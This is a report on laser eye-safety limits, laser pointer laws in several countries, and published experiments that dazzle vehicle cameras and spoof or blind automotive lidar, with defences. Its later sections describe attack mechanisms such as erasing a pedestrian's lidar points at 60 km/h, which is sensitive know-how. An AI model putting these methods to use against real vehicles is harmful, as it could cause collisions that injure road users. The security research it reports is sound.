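An automotive lidar can emit pulses with a peak power of tens of watts and still be in the safest laser class, because each pulse lasts only a few nanoseconds and carries very little energy. At 905 nanometres, ICNIRP's limit for one such pulse is about 5 millijoules per square metre, or 0.2 microjoules through a 7-millimetre pupil. A 5-nanosecond pulse can therefore peak at 40 watts without exceeding that limit. A continuous 1-milliwatt beam delivers the same energy in a fifth of a millisecond.

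When a laser emits repeated pulses, each pulse must stay within the limit for a single pulse, and the average over any period must stay within the limit for that period. The limit per pulse also falls when an eye receives more than 600 pulses during the assumed exposure. According to Schulmeister, under the IEC standard it does not fall below 40% of its original value.

A stationary beam that sent 100,000 of those 40 watt pulses a second into one eye would fail the second rule, because its average power would be 20 milliwatts, about 20 times the limit. But a scanning lidar spreads its pulses over the whole scene. If one pulse in a thousand enters a particular pupil, the average power falls to 0.02 milliwatts, well within the limit. The eye then receives 1,000 pulses in 10 seconds, which lowers the permitted peak power only slightly, to about 35 watts.

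A lidar with a wide outgoing beam could emit more than this and still be safe for the naked eye, because only part of each pulse would enter the pupil. The naked-eye test for Class 1 measures the light passing through a 7 millimetre opening at least 10 centimetres from the product, which is close enough to cover a child looking into a parked car's sensor. A second test covers viewing through binoculars or a telescope, and manufacturers may skip it only if the product is meant exclusively for indoor use and such viewing is not reasonably foreseeable. An automotive lidar therefore has to pass both tests to be Class 1. The second test reduces the benefit of a wide beam, because binoculars collect more of the beam than the naked eye does.

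The calculation depends on the scanner working. If a mirror jams, all the pulses go in one direction, so the lidar needs a way to detect the fault and cut the power. The FAA tells operators to assume that a scanned beam is stationary unless they can document both a fuller analysis and protection against scanning failure. IEC (2026), a technical specification published in February, updated the IEC's rules for measuring scanned beams.

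Lidars at 1,550 nanometres can use much stronger pulses than those at 905 nanometres, because ICNIRP's single-pulse limit per square metre is about 2 million times as high. The advantage shrinks over a long exposure because heat builds up in the cornea, and for 10 seconds or more the limit on average power is only about ten times as high.

### Binoculars and overlapping beams

Binoculars with lenses 50 millimetres wide collect about 50 times as much light as a fully open pupil, so they can extend the NOHD about sevenfold, from 16 metres to more than 110 metres for the 5 milliwatt pointer. Ordinary spectacles do not extend it, so this added risk affects birdwatchers and traffic observers more than drivers.

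Several beams can also exceed the MPE together even if each is within it alone. ICNIRP adds their effects if they damage the same tissue in the same way. For wavelengths with different limits, the FAA combines the hazard distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. By this method, four identical beams that travel together have twice the NOHD of one. The FAA warns that some lasers emit visible and infrared light in the same beam. Both can heat the retina, but the person sees only the visible light.

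A lidar's laser safety class applies to that product alone, but a pedestrian at a busy junction may be exposed to several lidars at once. At 905 nanometres, beams from clearly different directions form separate spots on the retina, so the combined hazard is lower than their total power suggests. At 1,550 nanometres, the eye does not focus the light, and beams from different directions can heat the same part of the cornea. At both wavelengths, scanning keeps the exposure from each lidar small.

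Little is known about the effects of exposure over years, which could matter to people who work near lidars every day. ICNIRP has found no sign of harm from such exposure so far, but it did not have enough data to set a limit for it. The MPE applies only to living tissue, so light that is safe for an eye may still damage a camera.

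## Which lasers may be sold, carried and tested outdoors?

American shops may sell laser pointers of up to 5 milliwatts. In the European Union and Britain the practical limit is 1 milliwatt, and Switzerland bans every pointer above Class 1. Most of these rules apply to companies that make, import or sell lasers, and far fewer apply to owners. Many of the rules cover only pointers, not lasers built for laboratories and industry.

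### United States

The FDA's performance standard appears in *Laser products*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR). Its Roman-numeral classes roughly match the international ones, with Class IIIa corresponding to Class 3R and Class IIIb to Class 3B. The standard sets no overall limit on power. A company may sell even a Class IV laser if it has the required labels and safety features, such as a removable key, a shutter and a signal that comes on before the beam.

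Section 1040.11 sets a stricter limit for lasers used in surveying, levelling or alignment and for those used in demonstration or entertainment. They may not exceed Class IIIa, which allows up to 5 milliwatts of visible light. Pointers belong to one or both of these groups. If the beam is invisible, the limit drops to Class I, because the classes in between exist only for visible light.

The FDA has become stricter about what counts as a pointer. According to FDA's *Important Information for Laser Pointer Manufacturers*, companies may sell stronger portable lasers that meet the standard, as long as nobody promotes them for pointing or amusement. That seemed to allow a powerful handheld laser advertised for lighting matches. FDA's *Surveying, Leveling, and Alignment Laser Products* (2023) closes most of this gap. It treats a handheld, battery-powered laser that sends a straight beam through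 open space as an alignment product because of its design, even if the seller adds a disclaimer or promotes it for heating things or scaring birds. This guidance does not bind the courts, so a seller could still challenge this reading.

Under the same guidance, a lidar that surveys or maps an area counts as a surveying product and is subject to the Class IIIa limit. A lidar made and promoted solely for measuring distance is exempt, because ranging needs more power. A car's lidar arguably both maps and measures distance. The distinction matters little for lidars that are already Class 1, and every lidar must stay within its class even if the scanner fails.

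Manufacturers can ask the FDA for a variance, which is permission to exceed the limit under certain conditions. The FDA might allow sales only to the police, for example, or require the laser to cut its power when someone comes within the nominal ocular hazard distance (NOHD).

Several other kinds of laser can exceed the 5 milliwatt limit without a variance, including lasers for communication, for measuring gases at a distance and for general or laboratory use, provided that nothing in their design or marketing suggests pointing or alignment. The limit also does not apply to a component sold to another manufacturer, which then becomes responsible for the finished product. Manufacturers can also take laser parts from products that were safe as sold. *If you are writing a laser law*, a guide for regulators, describes a company that in 2010 sold 1 watt handheld lasers containing diodes from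 office projectors.

The federal standard does not prohibit owning or carrying a laser of any power. Modifying a laser counts as manufacturing only when the person is in the business of making, assembling or modifying lasers, so the rule does not cover a hobbyist who alters one at home. The FDA can require a manufacturer to repair or replace an illegal product or refund its price, and customs officers can seize illegal products at the border.

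Several states require operators of Class IIIb lasers to register, and some places ban minors from possessing pointers. New Jersey's legislature voted in 2013 to ban sales of pointers above 1 milliwatt, but Governor Chris Christie vetoed the bill. He said the state had seen no criminal use of lasers between 1 and 5 milliwatts.

### European Union and Britain

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to sell consumers only safe products, but it sets no power limit for lasers. The limit comes from EN 50689, a European standard published in 2021. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/901* (European Commission, 2026) lists it among the standards that create a legal presumption of safety. Companies do not have to follow the standard, but Schulmeister (2024), who sat on the standard's drafting committee, warns in *EN 50689* that a company that ignores it will often struggle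 to persuade inspectors that its product is safe.

Under EN 50689, a laser product that appeals to children must be Class 1. Other consumer lasers may be Class 1 or Class 2, and a few may be Class 3R. The standard excludes Classes 1M, 2M, 3B and 4.

The committee took longest to agree on Class 3R. Some experts wanted to exclude it. Others pointed out that Americans had used 5 milliwatt pointers for years with little sign of injury. The compromise allows Class 3R for products such as builder's levels, if the manufacturer explains why a weaker beam would not work and the user has to take a deliberate step before the beam comes on.

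Pointers are not allowed to be Class 3R, more because of the danger to traffic than the risk of eye injury. Schulmeister considers the risk of injury from a 5 milliwatt pointer as low as from a laser level of the same power. But pointers are far more common and easier to misuse, and he gives targeting a driver as an example. The lower power limit for pointers helps only partly, because a 1 milliwatt beam can still flash-blind a driver.

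The standard's definition of a consumer product includes products that consumers are likely to use, even if the manufacturer did not intend them for consumers. Inspectors also look at how a product reaches the public. A laser for removing rust, for example, becomes a consumer product if a DIY shop rents it out. Lasers intended for professional use fall outside the standard, according to *Safety of laser products* (2021) from Estonia's standards body, EVS. A university can therefore buy a Class 4 laser.

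EU product law does not regulate possession, but member states can. France prohibits people from owning or using a laser above Class 2 except for professional purposes.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the general duty to sell only safe products, which is in the General Product Safety Regulations 2005. BSI's *Safety of laser products* describes the British edition of EN 50689, which has the same restrictions. *If you are writing a laser law* gives 1 milliwatt as the British limit for imported pointers.

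No British statute prohibits owning a stronger laser. Carrying one in public can be an offence under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which covers offensive weapons, but only if the person intends to injure somebody with it. Carrying one to switch off a street lamp would not be an offence under that Act.

### Switzerland

Since June 2019, Switzerland has banned the import, transit, supply and possession of laser pointers that are above Class 1 or have no class marking. Owners had one year to dispose of most banned pointers and two years for Class 2 pointers, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Laser Pointers* (2020). Class 1 pointers remain legal, but only for indoor use.

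The indoor rule exists because even a Class 1 beam can dazzle. A green Class 1 pointer emits up to 0.39 milliwatts. At that power, a beam with a divergence of 1 milliradian exceeds the FAA's flash-blindness level out to about 22 metres.

The Swiss office also cites a 2013 survey of about 2,000 people, which gives a rare indication of how often people dazzle drivers. In it, 11% said that a pointer had dazzled them at least once, and more than a tenth of those, or a little over 1% of everyone surveyed, had been driving some form of transport at the time. The figure relies on memory and does not show how many had accidents or near misses.

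Swiss law defines a pointer as a laser that is small enough to hold and guide by hand and is meant for pointing, entertainment, or repelling animals or people. The ban therefore does not cover a laboratory laser on a stand or a lidar on a car, although either could affect a vehicle's sensors.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia restricts laser pointers through both import rules and state law. The Customs (Prohibited Imports) Regulations 1956 require permission to import a handheld pointer that emits more than 1 milliwatt. New South Wales and Victoria class such pointers as prohibited weapons, so owning one without authorisation is an offence. In New South Wales, a person also needs a reasonable excuse, such as needing it for a lecture, to carry a pointer of any power in a public place.

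New Zealand also restricts laser pointers above 1 milliwatt. Its definition covers only handheld, battery-operated devices, so a mains-powered laser of the same strength does not count as a pointer.

| Jurisdiction | Making | Selling | Importing | Owning | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pointers up to 5 milliwatts; stronger lasers for other purposes | Same as making | Customs can seize products that break the standard | No federal limit; some state and local rules | No federal limit; some local rules |
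| European Union | Safe consumer products only; pointers in practice up to Class 2 | Same as making | Same as making | No EU limit; France bans private ownership above Class 2 | National law |
| Great Britain | Safe consumer products only; pointers in practice up to 1 milliwatt | Same as making | Same as making | No limit | An offence if the person intends to injure somebody |
| Switzerland | No separate rule, but the maker would possess the pointer | Pointers in Class 1 only | Pointers in Class 1 only | Pointers in Class 1 only | Pointers in Class 1 only, for use indoors |
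| Australia | State law | State law | Permission needed for pointers above 1 milliwatt | New South Wales and Victoria ban unauthorised pointers above 1 milliwatt | New South Wales requires a reasonable excuse for any pointer |

### Do the rules work?

Power limits are of little use when pointers are mislabelled, and tests have found many that are. Hadler, Tobares and Dowell (2013) describe the largest well-known test in *Random testing reveals excessive power in commercial laser pointers*. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, they measured 122 pointers labelled Class IIIa or 3R. Nearly 90% of the green pointers and about 44% of the red ones exceeded federal limits, and the highest power measured was 66.5 milliwatts. In Australia, Lee, Fox and colleagues (2016) found the same problem in a much smaller sample, reported in *Green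 lasers are beyond power limits mandated by safety standards*.

Green pointers do worse partly because many produce infrared light and convert it to green. A cheap pointer may lack the filter that should block the remaining infrared. Galang and colleagues (2010), also at the American laboratory, found that one inexpensive green pointer emitted 20 milliwatts of infrared.

A green pointer that emits 50 milliwatts instead of the 5 on its label has a nominal ocular hazard distance (NOHD) of about 50 metres instead of 16.

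No survey of similar size from the 2020s appears to exist, so the share of today's pointers that exceed their labels is unknown. The 2013 figures may now be too high or too low. Some green pointers now use diodes that emit green light directly and so have no infrared to leak, but powerful diodes have also become cheaper.

Bans have not stopped the trade either. Five years after the Swiss ban began, the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *pointeur laser ou non ?* (2024) reported that more and more dangerous pointers had been circulating in recent years and that most sales took place online. The Swiss Federal Office for Customs and Border Security's *Laser pointers* says that customs officers help enforce the ban, but a pen-sized device in a parcel is easy to miss. The 100-milliwatt pointer that injured a 13-year-old girl's retina was brought back from a holiday in Spain, where EU product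 safety law applies.

The limits still keep powerful pointers out of ordinary shops, which probably prevents some impulsive misuse, and they let the authorities act against a seller without waiting for an injury. Nobody seems to have measured whether drivers are dazzled less often after a ban. A pointer that complies with the American limit can still dazzle a driver, so even perfect enforcement would not eliminate the problem.

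### What a lawful outdoor test requires

A research team that wants to shine a laser at a vehicle outdoors can usually buy the equipment legally. It is harder to use it without endangering anyone or committing an offence that applies to the public.

The team first needs permission from the vehicle's owner or operator and from the site's owner. Consent removes most of the risk of being charged with criminal damage, tampering or computer misuse, but it covers only the property of the person who gives it, not a passing car or a neighbour's security camera. A lease on the vehicle or a loan agreement for the lidar may also restrict testing.

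A closed site keeps other road users out of the beam, but Britain's Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 still applies there because it is not limited to public roads. A visible beam that might dazzle a safety driver could breach the Act unless the team had a reasonable excuse. Properly planned research with the driver's agreement ought to count as a reasonable excuse, but it is safer to keep visible beams away from the driver.

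Before the test, a laser safety officer, the person responsible for controlling laser hazards, should assess the whole path of the beam. The FDA refers operators of Class IIIb lasers to the American ANSI Z136 standards, which cover appointing this officer, training operators and using warning signs. One standard in the series, Z136.6, is for outdoor use. British employers must also assess the risk to their staff under the Control of Artificial Optical Radiation at Work Regulations 2010.

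The assessment compares the nominal ocular hazard distance (NOHD) with the size of the site. A 1 watt green beam with a divergence of 1 milliradian has an NOHD of 224 metres, so a shorter track needs a solid barrier behind the target. Binoculars could extend that distance to about 1.6 kilometres. Windscreens and road signs can also reflect the beam, and reflective signs are designed to send light back towards its source, where the team is standing. Nobody can see where a stray infrared beam has gone.

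The team must also consider aircraft, even if it aims at a car. A beam tilted one degree upwards is about 87 metres above the ground after 5 kilometres, and a green 1 watt beam can still cause glare at that distance. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, the international recommendation is that no beam in any airspace should exceed the maximum permissible exposure unless the operator has notified the aviation authority and received its approval. In Britain, operators notify the Civil Aviation Authority. In the United States, the FAA asks for at least 30 days' notice before an outdoor operation that could affect aircraft. The FAA routinely raises no objection to laser shows that exceed its limits if the organisers give notice and post spotters who can shut off the beam, according to *If you are writing a laser law*.

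After the test, researchers following responsible disclosure report the weakness privately to the makers of the vehicle and the sensor, agree on a reasonable time to fix it, and then publish. A software update may take weeks, but a weakness in the sensor itself may last as long as the cars are in use. In that case, the researchers can publish the result and its conditions but leave out the settings needed to repeat the attack.

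### Legal protection for good-faith research

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must test in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use what they learn mainly to improve security. A spoofing test on a closed track could meet those conditions, but the same test on unsuspecting drivers would not, even if the researchers planned to use the results to improve security.

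This protection is only a prosecution policy, so courts do not have to accept it as a defence. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also covers only computer crime, so it does not protect a researcher whose beam hits an aircraft or whose test injures somebody.

A separate exemption from US copyright law, which the Librarian of Congress renewed in October 2024, allows researchers to bypass software locks for good-faith security research on a device that they acquired lawfully or whose owner has agreed. The exemption can help a team study a lidar's software, but the team does not need it to aim a beam at the lidar, because doing so bypasses no lock.

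Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 came into force without a defence for security researchers. Ministers said in December 2025 that they intended to create one. Without it, a British researcher depends on permission from the vehicle's owner or operator. Prosecutors can decide that a case is not in the public interest, but researchers cannot count on this. A new defence in the 1990 Act would not automatically apply to section 22A of the Road Traffic Act or to the Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018, so a researcher testing on a public road would still have to show lawful authority or a reasonable justification.

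## What have experiments on vehicle cameras and lidar shown?

On a private test road, researchers used a roadside laser to hide a pedestrian from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The same system made a small self-driving vehicle run into an inflatable car at about 5 kilometres an hour. Nobody appears to have published a laser attack on a commercial robotaxi, whose software can compare data from several kinds of sensor. Many other results come from simulations or from tests on a single sensor a few metres from the laser.

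### Dazzling a camera

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the first tests of a vehicle camera against deliberate interference. In a laboratory, the researchers dazzled a commercial driver-assistance camera with lasers and LEDs from no more than 2 metres away. The camera was not controlling a vehicle, so the test could not show how a car would respond to losing the camera's image.

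A laser can dazzle a camera from much farther than 2 metres. A 5 milliwatt pointer with a divergence of 1 milliradian delivers about 0.6 watts per square metre at 100 metres. Even before the lens concentrates the light, that is about three times the level that saturates Peng and colleagues' camera at an exposure of a hundredth of a second. Saturating a few pixels is therefore easy at road distances, but keeping the beam on a moving lens long enough to hide something important is harder.

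Petit and colleagues suggested fitting several cameras, lenses that darken in strong light, and filters that block infrared, though these filters do not block visible lasers. Peng and colleagues designed a patterned optical element that spreads out laser light before it reaches the sensor, along with software that restores the picture. They designed the system for light up to a million times the saturation level, but trained it on images with simulated lasers, not on a car.

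Software can also detect that a camera has failed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reports that Tesla's cars show an alert when all three front cameras stop working properly. An alert helps only if a person is ready to drive or the car can stop safely without the cameras.

### Turning a red light green

*Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a laser could change the colour that software recognised in a traffic light. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a flickering laser can colour only some rows, producing a coloured stripe across the image. When the stripe covered the traffic light, the software sometimes mistook red for green or green for red.

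The team tested five cameras and two recognition systems. The highest success rate was 86.25% for making a system mistake a green light for red, and 30% for the more dangerous error of mistaking red for green. The attack worked over successive frames against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away.

These tests measured the colour the software reported. They did not show a self-driving car running a red light on a road. A false red would probably make a car stop, which is less dangerous but could still cause a rear-end collision. The team proposes redesigning how the sensor reads its rows, which would require new cameras.

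### Infrared light on a traffic sign

An attacker can also aim at a traffic sign, which avoids having to track a moving car. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser at traffic signs. The signs looked ordinary to people, but cameras without an infrared filter recorded the reflected light as an extra pattern, and the software misread the signs.

The team tested four cameras that respond to infrared and two kinds of sign recognition software. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of stationary indoor tests and at least 80.5% of outdoor tests from a moving vehicle. A defence meant to certify results as safe from tampering gave a wrong certificate in at least 33.5% of cases. The team's own detector, which looks for the physical traits of reflected infrared laser light, caught 96% of the attacks.

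The result depends on whether the camera has a good infrared filter, which would remove most of the pattern. Some vehicle cameras lack one because infrared light helps them see at night. The experiment tested only the camera and the recognition software, and a car that also compares signs with a stored map could reject an implausible reading.

### Phone cameras damaged by a car's lidar

A lidar can damage a camera by accident. In 2025 a widely shared video showed a phone zooming in on the 1,550-nanometre roof lidar of a Volvo EX90. Coloured spots appeared in the picture and stayed. Volvo then told the motoring site The Drive that people should avoid pointing a camera directly at a lidar, because the laser light could damage the camera's sensor.

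In January 2019, a visitor to CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas, photographed a 1,550-nanometre lidar made by AEye and found permanent bright spots and lines in every later picture. AEye offered to replace his Sony camera, which had cost about $2,000. The company's chief executive said that its lidar was safe for eyes, but that cameras could be up to a thousand times more sensitive to lasers than eyes.

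Water in the eye shields the retina from light at 1,550 nanometres, but a camera has no such protection. Its glass lens lets much of the light through and focuses it on the sensor. Although silicon barely responds to light at this wavelength, materials in the sensor can still absorb enough of it to heat up.

Neither incident was a controlled test, and neither shows the distance or irradiance at which damage begins. Both people pointed a camera straight at a lidar, and the phone in the video was using its telephoto lens. A car's wide-angle camera usually has a smaller opening and spends less time facing any one lidar, so the risk to passing cars is probably lower.

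### From ten false points to thousands

The earliest lidar attacks gave attackers little control over the false readings they produced. Petit and colleagues sent a lidar's own pulses back to it from 1 metre away. This created false points, but none could appear closer to the lidar than the attacker's device, so a car would have had more need to brake for the device than for the false points.

In 2017, Shin and colleagues overcame that limit but created only about ten false points. They also used a strong continuous beam to hide a 41 by 42 centimetre metal plate for less than four seconds. By 2020, researchers could create about 200 false points, enough for some software to report a vehicle. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues created more than 6,000 and drew recognisable cars, people and letters in the point cloud.

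Most of this work used the Velodyne VLP-16, an older spinning lidar with a fixed, well-documented scan pattern. An attacker who knows when such a lidar will fire next can make a false echo appear at a chosen distance. Newer lidars are not necessarily as predictable.

### Making an obstacle disappear

Hiding a real object can be more dangerous than creating a false one, because the car may drive into the hidden object. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo from each direction. The lidar or the car's software then discards echoes from very close by, since they often come from rain or the car's own roof. A strong false echo that seems very close therefore replaces the genuine one and is then discarded, leaving no echo from the real object.

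The team tested a VLP-16 lidar. Indoors, with the laser 2.5 metres away, they could reliably erase everything in a 45-degree sector. Outdoors, the attack worked at up to 10 metres but removed fewer points as the distance grew. At 5 metres it was weaker by day than by night, possibly because sunlight contains infrared at the lidar's wavelength.

In another outdoor test, a person walked in front of a stationary vehicle with the laser 8 metres from the lidar. All the lidar points from the person vanished for about 17 seconds, and software from the open-source driving system Autoware detected nothing there.

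The moving tests were much less demanding than ordinary traffic. The team drove a car at about 5 kilometres an hour towards a traffic cone 5 metres ahead, using a cone instead of a person for safety. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's lidar points in 92.7% of cases, and all of them in 83.6%. It missed points because the aiming was imprecise.

Cao and colleagues simulated the effect on driving. They assumed that the attack removed every point in the chosen sector, and fed the result to Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated car accelerated towards its set speed of 32 kilometres an hour instead of slowing down for the obstacle. It could hit the obstacle even if the attack hid it for only 40% of the journey.

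### Newer lidars

Two features of newer lidars make attacks harder. Randomised timing varies when each pulse leaves, so an attacker cannot predict it. Pulse fingerprinting marks the pulses with a changing pattern, and the lidar rejects echoes that do not match. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another in traffic rather than to stop attackers.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested nine lidars, old and new, from up to 10 metres away. The researchers could place a false object of a chosen shape only in the VLP-16, although most earlier studies had assumed that an attacker could do this. Randomised timing defeated the method that Cao and colleagues had used to hide obstacles.

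Fingerprinting did not stop a cruder attack, in which the researchers flooded the lidar with pulses without trying to match its timing. The false echoes scattered the genuine points at random, which hid objects just as well. On a lidar without fingerprinting, the flood removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars.

Fingerprinting was a much stronger defense. The flood succeeded in only 2.1% of attempts against a lidar that used it, probably when a few pulses matched the expected pattern by chance.

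That protection weakened within two years. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025 by much the same group, tested a stronger flood on two fingerprinting lidars made by the Chinese company Hesai. The original method had removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, but the new one removed 100% on one lidar and 96% on the other, with the laser 2 metres away and nothing moving.

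The improved attack covered only a narrow sector. On one of the two lidars, the removal rate fell from 96% to 38% when the sector widened from 20 to 60 degrees. Even the original flood worked on a third lidar with fingerprinting, the Livox Mid-360. A data sheet that lists fingerprinting therefore does not show how much protection it gives.

### A car at 60 kilometres an hour

The 2025 study also tested the attack on a road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian who stood 2 metres outside the lane. The laser was at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and followed the car automatically from up to 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour.

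Speed made little difference, so the tracking was good enough for the fastest runs. The equipment cost about $2,300, not counting some $11,400 of laboratory instruments and a laptop.

The table gives the share of measurements in which the software missed the pedestrian, with and without an attack on the lidar. The attack figures are for 60 kilometres an hour.

| Distance from the pedestrian | No fingerprinting: normal | No fingerprinting: attack | Fingerprinting: normal | Fingerprinting: attack |
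|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 metres | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 to 60 metres | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 to 50 metres | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30 to 40 metres | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20 to 30 metres | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 to 20 metres | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0 to 10 metres | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the lidar that lacked fingerprinting, a Livox Horizon, the software almost never detected the pedestrian until the car was about 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs about that distance to stop, even if it brakes without delay. At that speed, it gets from 70 metres away to 20 metres away in three seconds, so the attack does not have to last long.

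Results for the fingerprinting lidar, a Hesai AT128, were more mixed. The attack hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the laser. Below 10 metres, it missed the pedestrian less often during the attack than without it, so something other than the laser must also have affected the results. One reason for the poor detection without the laser may be that the two lidars were tested with different detection software.

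Sato and colleagues blame the weaker attack at close range mainly on their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's pulses. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car that regains its view 30 metres from a pedestrian has 10 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, to spare beyond its braking distance. It might stop in time if its software reacted to the first few detections, but better attack equipment could remove that margin.

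The team also created a false wall in front of a moving car in tests with a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older lidar with a predictable scan. At 60 kilometres an hour, the wall averaged 1,016 points at a distance of 20 to 30 metres and 248 at 50 to 60 metres. A false obstacle can cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans, whereas an attack that hides a pedestrian has to keep working from scan to scan.

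The road was flat and straight, and the researchers knew the height of the lidar in advance. Their system could turn only from side to side. A hill, a bend or a passing lorry would have made the test harder.

### A vehicle that drove itself

A person was driving in the road tests, so the lidar did not affect the braking. To test the complete system, Sato and colleagues fitted a VLP-32c lidar to a small electric development vehicle controlled by Autoware, a self-driving software package. They believe this was the first lidar spoofing test on a vehicle driven by such software.

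Without the laser, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable model the size of an SUV. During the attack, it did not detect the model and ran into it. The laser stood 5 metres from the model, and the vehicle travelled at about 5 kilometres an hour to avoid damaging the site. In the opposite test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 kilometres an hour when it stopped in front of a false wall, and it stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

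These are the strongest results for a complete driving system, but the conditions were narrow. The researchers ran the tests only at night, for safety. The vehicle had an older lidar, and its software found obstacles by grouping lidar points, a simpler method than the trained detectors in many newer systems. The tests do not show that a vehicle using cameras or radar to confirm obstacles would have crashed.

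The team argues that the same outcome is very likely at higher speeds, because the attack hid a pedestrian at 60 kilometres an hour. That inference is reasonable for a similar vehicle that relies on lidar but weaker for a robotaxi, and the researchers accept that companies such as Waymo may have their own defences. They told several makers of automated vehicles about the weakness before publishing.

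### Sending a car to the wrong place

Many automated vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves by matching the point cloud to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes real-world tests on ground vehicles in which false points shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 metres. All three location programs tested were vulnerable. Lanes are usually less than 4 metres wide, so an error of that size could take a car into oncoming traffic.

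Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in cities and indoors, where walls and corners give the software plenty of genuine points to match. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, report that false points that move over time work much better there. They also propose a defence that compares the position estimated from the lidar with one calculated from motion sensors inside the vehicle. These sensors are a useful check because a laser cannot affect them through the lidar. In their tests, the defence detected the attacks and reduced the resulting error.

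Not every optical attack needs a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors can also create false obstacles and hide real ones.

### Do cameras correct a false lidar reading?

A car that combines lidar with other sensors may still detect a person whose lidar points have disappeared, depending on how its software handles conflicting sensor data.

Cao and colleagues tested three programs that combine camera and lidar data. They took recorded street scenes and deleted the pedestrians' lidar points by computer, leaving the camera images unchanged. Detection rates fell from 73%, 80% and 63% to 4%, 3% and 0%. The third program confirmed an obstacle only if the camera and lidar detections overlapped by at least half, so it could never confirm an object missing from the lidar data. Software that brakes when either sensor detects a person would resist this attack better, but would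 also stop for more false obstacles.

The largest comparison is also a simulation. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) started with Waymo's public recordings of real traffic. They added false vehicles or removed real ones by computer, based on the capabilities reported in earlier laser experiments. They then tested nine detection programs on the resulting set of more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives.

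Hiding real objects worked more often than adding false ones. When the attack covered a sector 20 degrees wide, it hid the target in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the program. In a 60 degree sector, where more genuine points survived, it succeeded in 50% to 77% of cases. The programs detected false vehicles, made of 500 to 1,000 points and fixed in one place on the road, in 32% to 54% of cases.

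The only program that also used cameras did little better. It missed the target in every case at 20 degrees and in 68% of cases at 60 degrees, and it detected 37% of the false vehicles as real. Adding a camera did not reliably prevent these errors, but one program is not enough to draw conclusions about all combined systems.

The ATLAS results also show that a program's accuracy in ordinary traffic does not reliably predict its resistance to attack. The programs that performed best on normal data were better at finding objects after an attack had removed points, but were more likely to accept false vehicles. The researchers suspect that these false detections result from a common training method in which developers copy cars from one scene and paste them into another, which may teach programs to accept a group of points that does not fit its surroundings.

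Programs that combine several scans recovered quickly once an attack stopped. In one example, the share of missed targets dropped from about 90% to about 15% with the first clean scan, even though the earlier scans were still corrupted. An attacker therefore has to succeed on almost every scan, so small errors in tracking a moving car matter more.

ATLAS counts an object as hidden unless the program draws a box that closely matches the object's true position and size. This is a strict test, because a car might still brake for a badly placed box. The data come from Waymo's recordings, not from its current sensors or driving software, so the results do not measure how a Waymo robotaxi would respond. ATLAS leaves tests with real lasers to future work.

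In their 2025 survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar. They think a moving false object farther away is more practical, because the car may predict a collision and brake. For *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies and found that few attacked combined sensors and that there was too little testing in real traffic. Their own attack, which pairs an infrared laser aimed at the camera with lidar spoofing, produced convincing false objects, but only in a simulation.

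### How well do lidar defences work?

Randomised timing has the clearest record. It prevents an attacker from placing a false object at a chosen distance but does not stop a flood of pulses. Fingerprinting stopped most of the original flood but not the stronger version. Sato and colleagues urge manufacturers to improve both features.

Laser safety limits restrict how complex a lidar's fingerprint can be, which makes it harder to protect pedestrians from attacks on the lidar. A more complex pattern requires more pulses, and doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the average power reaching a person's eye. The manufacturer could weaken each pulse, but this would shorten the lidar's range.

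Cao and colleagues proposed two other checks, which look for signs of an attack in the point cloud. Objects that block the lidar's light leave empty areas, or shadows, behind them, and the first check looks for false shadows. It detected 91.2% of attacks and cleared 82.5% of normal data. At that rate, a car that checks ten scans a second would raise too many false alarms for the check to be workable, unless further tests filtered them out. The second check, based on the horizontal direction of the points, detected every attack and cleared 99.98% of normal data.

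Even a false alarm rate of 0.02% means one false alarm in 5,000 checks, or about one every eight minutes at ten scans a second. A car could require several alarms in a row before it reacted. The researchers designed the check for their own attack, and the later flood leaves a different pattern.

According to Sato and colleagues, that flood should be easy to detect because it scatters points at random, which ordinary scenes do not. They suggest that the car slow down when this happens, as a driver would in fog, but they did not measure how well this works.

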